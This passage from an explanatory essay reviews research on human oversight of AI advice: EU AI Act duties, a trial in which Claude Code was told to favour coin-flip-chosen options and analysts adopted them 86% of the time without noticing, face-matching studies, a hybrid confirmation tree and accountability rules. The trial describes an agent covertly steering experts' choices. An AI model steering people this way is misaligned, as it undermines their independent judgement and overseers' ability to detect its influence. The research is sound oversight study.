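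Another article requires organisations that use such systems to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together, these rules address whether the overseer can notice an error, will reject the advice and has the power to do so. Other laws, not Article 14, determine who is liable when oversight fails.

These duties do not apply yet. A July 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

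The requirement to stay aware of overreliance may be the hardest to meet. Article 14 requires effective oversight but sets no test for it, such as the share of planted errors that overseers must catch. A provider could warn users about automation bias in a manual and consider the duty fulfilled, but users can know about the bias and still not recognise when it affects them.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. At least two competent people must separately verify the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Both people might know the AI's answer before they check the match, so their opinions may be less independent than they seem.

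### Experts who followed a coin flip

*How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that people often assume an expert working with an AI agent still makes the decisions that matter, while the agent does the calculations. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a trial reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, which Anthropic published in October 2026. They asked 50 analysts to work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for about an hour. The analysts estimated how much an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommended whether to expand or end the programme.

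The analysts made four decisions, each with two defensible options. For example, they could measure productivity by yield per hectare or relative to operating costs, and they could assess all the cooperative's farms or only those in the programme. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent was told to favour. The agent had to argue honestly and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know that the agent had been told to favour an option.

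The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. The rate for individual decisions ranged from 81% to 92%. An analyst who ignored the agent would still match it half the time by chance, so the coin flip that picked the agent's option seems to have determined about 72% of the decisions (72% plus half of the remaining 28% makes 86%).

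Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent favoured the other option and 6% of the time when it agreed with them.

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When the agent favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured ending the programme. The effect was not significant in the main analysis (p = 0.069). TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that this was a one-tailed test, so a two-tailed p-value would be about twice as large.

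But by then the agent had already influenced the calculations behind the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the options it had been assigned to favour correctly predicted whether the recommendation was to expand or end the programme 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An agent may therefore be able to steer a conclusion by influencing the choices that lead to it, but this result needs testing in a new experiment.

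The trial has other limits. The researchers instructed the agent to favour one option, so its influence may be weaker in ordinary work. They used a single task with artificial data, and the analysts knew the statistical methods but not farming. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, nearly a third of the analysts had at most two years' experience in analysis, and the researchers registered their plan after 17 people had started.

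Without such instructions, the agent still chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Teams that use the same model could therefore reach the same conclusion and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation, like the three people in the earlier example who all adopt one AI's answer.

None of the analysts had a human advisor. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that another 11 analysts in the trial chose to work without an AI agent. A colleague who spoke first and argued for only one option might have been just as influential. KIberblick compares the agent's effect to anchoring, in which the first suggestion pulls later judgements towards it, and which also occurs in meetings without AI. The trial is therefore good evidence that experts follow an agent, but it cannot show that they follow it more than they would a person.

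It also does not show that they would have done better without the agent. Three of the 50 who used the agent made serious methodological errors, compared with six of the 11 who worked without it. But those 11 had less experience on average, and the researchers did not assign them at random, so the agent may not explain the difference.

### Why asking the overseer is not enough

After the task, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

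Asking the analysts in this trial whether they had exercised independent judgement would have been of little use, because neither their sense of ownership nor their confidence would have identified those who deferred most to the agent. According to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, the agent influenced analysts who saw the recommendation as their own about as much as those who gave it more credit. KIberblick adds that analysts who always took the agent's side were as confident in their recommendation as the others.

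The analysts may not have been hiding anything. They had to explain why they chose an option, and a good argument is a good reason to choose it, whoever thought of it first. Someone persuaded by an honest argument can fairly call the decision their own. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. That matters to anyone who treats an expert's signature as proof of independent judgement, because the signature looks the same either way.

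Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI reveals only part of its influence. Because both options were defensible, a review that looked for mistakes would also have missed this influence, and the trial measured reliance rather than overreliance.

The trial could detect the agent's influence only because it randomised which option the agent favoured. An organisation could similarly vary, from time to time, which of two defensible options its agent recommends, or plant errors in practice cases and count how many its staff catch. These suggestions are inferred from the trial's design, as the trial did not test any method of oversight.

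Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents present the best argument for each option or ask for the expert's opinion first. In their trial, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position in 77% of decisions. But having analysts take a position first is unlikely to be enough. The switching rates imply that if the agent disagreed with half of the analysts who took a position first, that group still ended up on its side about 77% of the time.

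### Judging before seeing the advice

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested whether people do better if they look at a case before seeing the AI's advice. In three online experiments with 80, 77 and 86 people, participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI was right for 92.5% of the pairs. Participants knew it could be wrong, but not how often.

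In the first experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically for half of the pairs, and people had to request it for the other half, which they did 27% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ reliably between the two arrangements. People followed the advice more often when they had asked for it, probably because they asked when they were unsure. When they did not ask, they avoided some of the AI's errors but also missed some of its correct answers.

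In the second experiment, participants always saw the AI's answer. A score showing how similar the two faces were appeared automatically for half of the pairs. For the other half, participants could request the score, and they did so 13% of the time. They were no more accurate when the score was available on request than when it was always shown.

In the third, each person judged equal shares of the pairs in three ways: without the AI, with its answer shown at once, and by answering alone first and then seeing the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. When it did, they could change their answer, and they did so 44% of the time. The table shows their errors as a share of all decisions.

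| | AI's answer shown at once | Own answer first, AI's only if different |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected correct advice | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 2.12% | 0.90% |
| Made the AI's mistake without seeing its advice | Not applicable | 1.92% |
| All errors | 7.70% | 6.83% |

Both arrangements were better than having no AI, but they did not differ significantly from each other. Kokje and colleagues report less overreliance when people answered first. However, the percentages in the table's second row are not comparable, because the 2.12% includes people who would have made the same mistake without advice, while the 0.90% excludes those people, who are counted in the next row.

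A fairer comparison uses only the pairs that the AI got wrong. People were wrong on 26% of these pairs when they answered alone and 28% when they saw the AI's answer immediately. When they answered first and then learned that the AI disagreed, some gave up a correct answer, and the final error rate was 38%. By this measure, answering first let more of the AI's mistakes through. The size of the effect is uncertain because each person saw only three wrong predictions under each arrangement, and people may have taken less care with a first answer that they might be able to change.

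A check that begins only when the human and the AI disagree cannot catch a mistake they share. Having people answer before they see the AI's advice seems useful mainly because it records what they first thought, so an organisation can see how often the AI changes people's minds.

The participants were members of the public, not passport officers. None of these experiments compared the AI with a human advisor, but Kokje and colleagues cite an earlier face-matching experiment that did. Its participants trusted the AI's judgement more than another person's, although they were about equally accurate with either.

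### The hybrid confirmation tree

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose that people should not see the AI's answer at all while they are deciding. Their procedure, the hybrid confirmation tree, works as follows:

1. A person judges the case alone.
2. The AI judges the same case separately.
3. If the two agree, their answer is final.
4. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer either, judges the case and decides it.

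For a yes-or-no question, this gives the same result as a majority vote among two people and an AI, but the second person takes part only when their vote can matter. In the earlier majority example, people were right 70% of the time, the AI was right 75% of the time and their mistakes were independent. The tree's accuracy would then be:

(0.7 × 0.75) + (0.7 × 0.25 × 0.7) + (0.3 × 0.75 × 0.7) = 80.5%

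The first term covers cases in which the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover cases in which only one of them is right and the second person sides with that one. The second person has to judge 40% of the cases.

The researchers tested the procedure on ten existing datasets rather than asking anyone to use it. They used the answers people gave without AI to calculate what answers the tree would have given. The datasets held more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. The tree was more accurate than people with ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, with a 95% interval from 3.73 to 5.27.

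The gain came from how the two methods resolved disagreements between the first person and the AI:

| Who was right at first | Final answer right, ordinary advice | Final answer right, tree |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 34% | 71% |
| The person | 80% | 47% |

People who received advice usually kept their own answer, whether it was right or wrong. The tiebreaker had no earlier answer to defend, so sided with a correct AI about twice as often as advice recipients did. But the tiebreaker also sided with a wrong AI more than half the time, because people tended to make mistakes on the same cases as the AI.

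The tree therefore improved decisions overall, although people using it missed more of the AI's errors. Their decisions were 10.4 points more accurate than with ordinary advice when the AI was right, and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. The gains outweighed the losses because the AI was right in 77% of cases. If these differences stayed the same, the tree would be better whenever the AI was right more than about 53% of the time. A hospital that wants the most correct diagnoses might choose the tree, while a regulator who wants people to catch the AI's mistakes might prefer ordinary advice.

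The tree also needs more staff than ordinary advice, which takes only one person per case. With the tree, a second person had to judge 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. A fairer test would give ordinary advice the same extra time, for instance by getting a second opinion whenever someone rejects the AI's recommendation. People may also behave differently when a tree is in actual use. The first person might take less care, knowing that someone else will settle disagreements, and the tiebreaker would know that the case was disputed.

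The tree's benefit also depends on how accurate the person and the tiebreaker are. On average, the least accurate third of people gained 8 points from the tree compared with ordinary advice, and the most accurate third gained 1.9. But people paired with a tiebreaker from the least accurate third did worse than with ordinary advice. Berger and colleagues suggest making senior staff the tiebreakers, which is feasible because they would see only the disputed cases.

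### Explanations and better AI

Explanations should help people notice when an AI is wrong. In a 2026 experiment with 200 people, they directly reduced some errors but also raised trust in the AI and shifted responsibility towards it. The last two effects could weaken human oversight, because people who trust an AI more and feel that it shares the responsibility may have less reason to look for its mistakes.

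Berger and colleagues also compared their tree with 16 versions of AI advice that included explanations. The tree was more accurate in 11 comparisons, about equally accurate in two and less accurate in three. All three of the worse results came from a task of spotting fake hotel reviews. People working without help were right only 51% of the time on this task, so a second person's answer was little better than chance. Among expert dermatologists, explanations did not improve on plain advice, while the tree was about three points more accurate.

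A more accurate AI can make people less attentive. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), an experiment in which 181 recruiters assessed job applications with AI systems of different quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on the applications and judged them less accurately than recruiters with the weaker one. The experiment predates today's chatbots and agents, so it is a poor guide to the size of the effect now.

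Reviewers probably still have a reason to check AI advice less carefully, because they rarely find errors when the AI is reliable. If an AI is wrong in 10% of cases and a reviewer catches half of its errors, she catches one error for every 20 cases she checks, on average. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, she must check 200 to catch one. Inc. Russia reports a similar warning from a Drexel University professor that employees learn from months of reliable performance that checking rarely changes the result. When the AI does fail, their employer still expects them to intervene and take responsibility.

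Better AI can lead to better decisions even when reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose a reviewer never rejects correct advice. If the AI is right 90% of the time and she catches 80% of its errors, 98% of the final decisions are right. If the AI is right 99% of the time and she catches only half of its errors, 99.5% are right. Her review adds little in the second case, so an organisation should not present her approval as a strong safeguard.

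### Accountability and control

The threat of being sued could give people a reason to check AI advice more carefully. A 2026 study asked 282 people to act as mock jurors in a case against a radiologist who had worked with AI. About 75% found the radiologist at fault when the scan was read once, compared with 53% when it was read twice. If the two groups were about the same size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly 11 to 33 percentage points.

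This kind of liability could encourage hospitals to pay for a second reading. But the jurors judged how the radiologist had worked, so their verdicts don't show whether a second reading catches more errors. A hospital might add a quick second reading that protects the radiologist from lawsuits without helping the patient.

The argument for stronger accountability is that people have little reason to examine advice if they face no consequences for approving it. But Tolmeijer and colleagues warned that the reviewer may take the blame for a mistake she could not have found or prevented. The company that chose the system, the deadline and the number of cases per hour would then have less reason to change them.

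The experiments on responsibility suggest that people partly take into account how much the human did or could do. Observers held a reviewer less responsible when an AI had done most of the analysis, and overseers with only one permitted action felt less responsible for a crash. But courts and employers may judge differently, and an overseer who feels little responsibility can still lose their job.

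Holding reviewers accountable seems most useful when they have enough time, information and authority to change the outcome. When they do not, it makes more sense to hold the organisation responsible for how it set up the check. This is a judgement about incentives and fairness, since none of the experiments compared the two policies.

### How a group could check an AI

Most of the evidence on oversight comes from people who decided alone, so recommendations for groups are largely inferred from it. The best-supported change is for members to write down their own answers before anyone sees the AI's. In Natali and colleagues' small study, students did this, and teams switched from correct answers to the AI's wrong ones less often than individuals did. However, the face-matching results show that people who answer first can still be persuaded to abandon a correct answer.

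The group should also keep members' first answers and compare them with the final decision. If members often move to the AI's answer and rarely away from it, the chair can ask what new information or argument changed their minds. This works better than asking members whether they felt influenced, since the analysts showed so little sign of it in their own accounts.

Disagreements could go to someone outside the group who has seen neither the AI's answer nor the discussion. This person would serve the same role as the tiebreaker in the confirmation tree, although Berger and colleagues did not study groups that talk. The group should also send some unanimous decisions to such a person, because neither the tree nor the face-matching procedure can detect a mistake that the human and the AI both make.

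Choices with more than one defensible answer need a different approach, because an outsider cannot say which answer is correct. The group could ask the AI for the strongest case for each option, which Herdagdelen and colleagues propose but did not test in their trial. The group could instead assign one member to argue against the AI's recommendation, though that member may do so half-heartedly.

Finally, the group should name a person who can reject the AI's advice or delay the decision, because otherwise each member can assume that someone else has checked the advice. The named person needs time to check it, and the other members should remain answerable for their own votes so that she does not take the blame for everyone.
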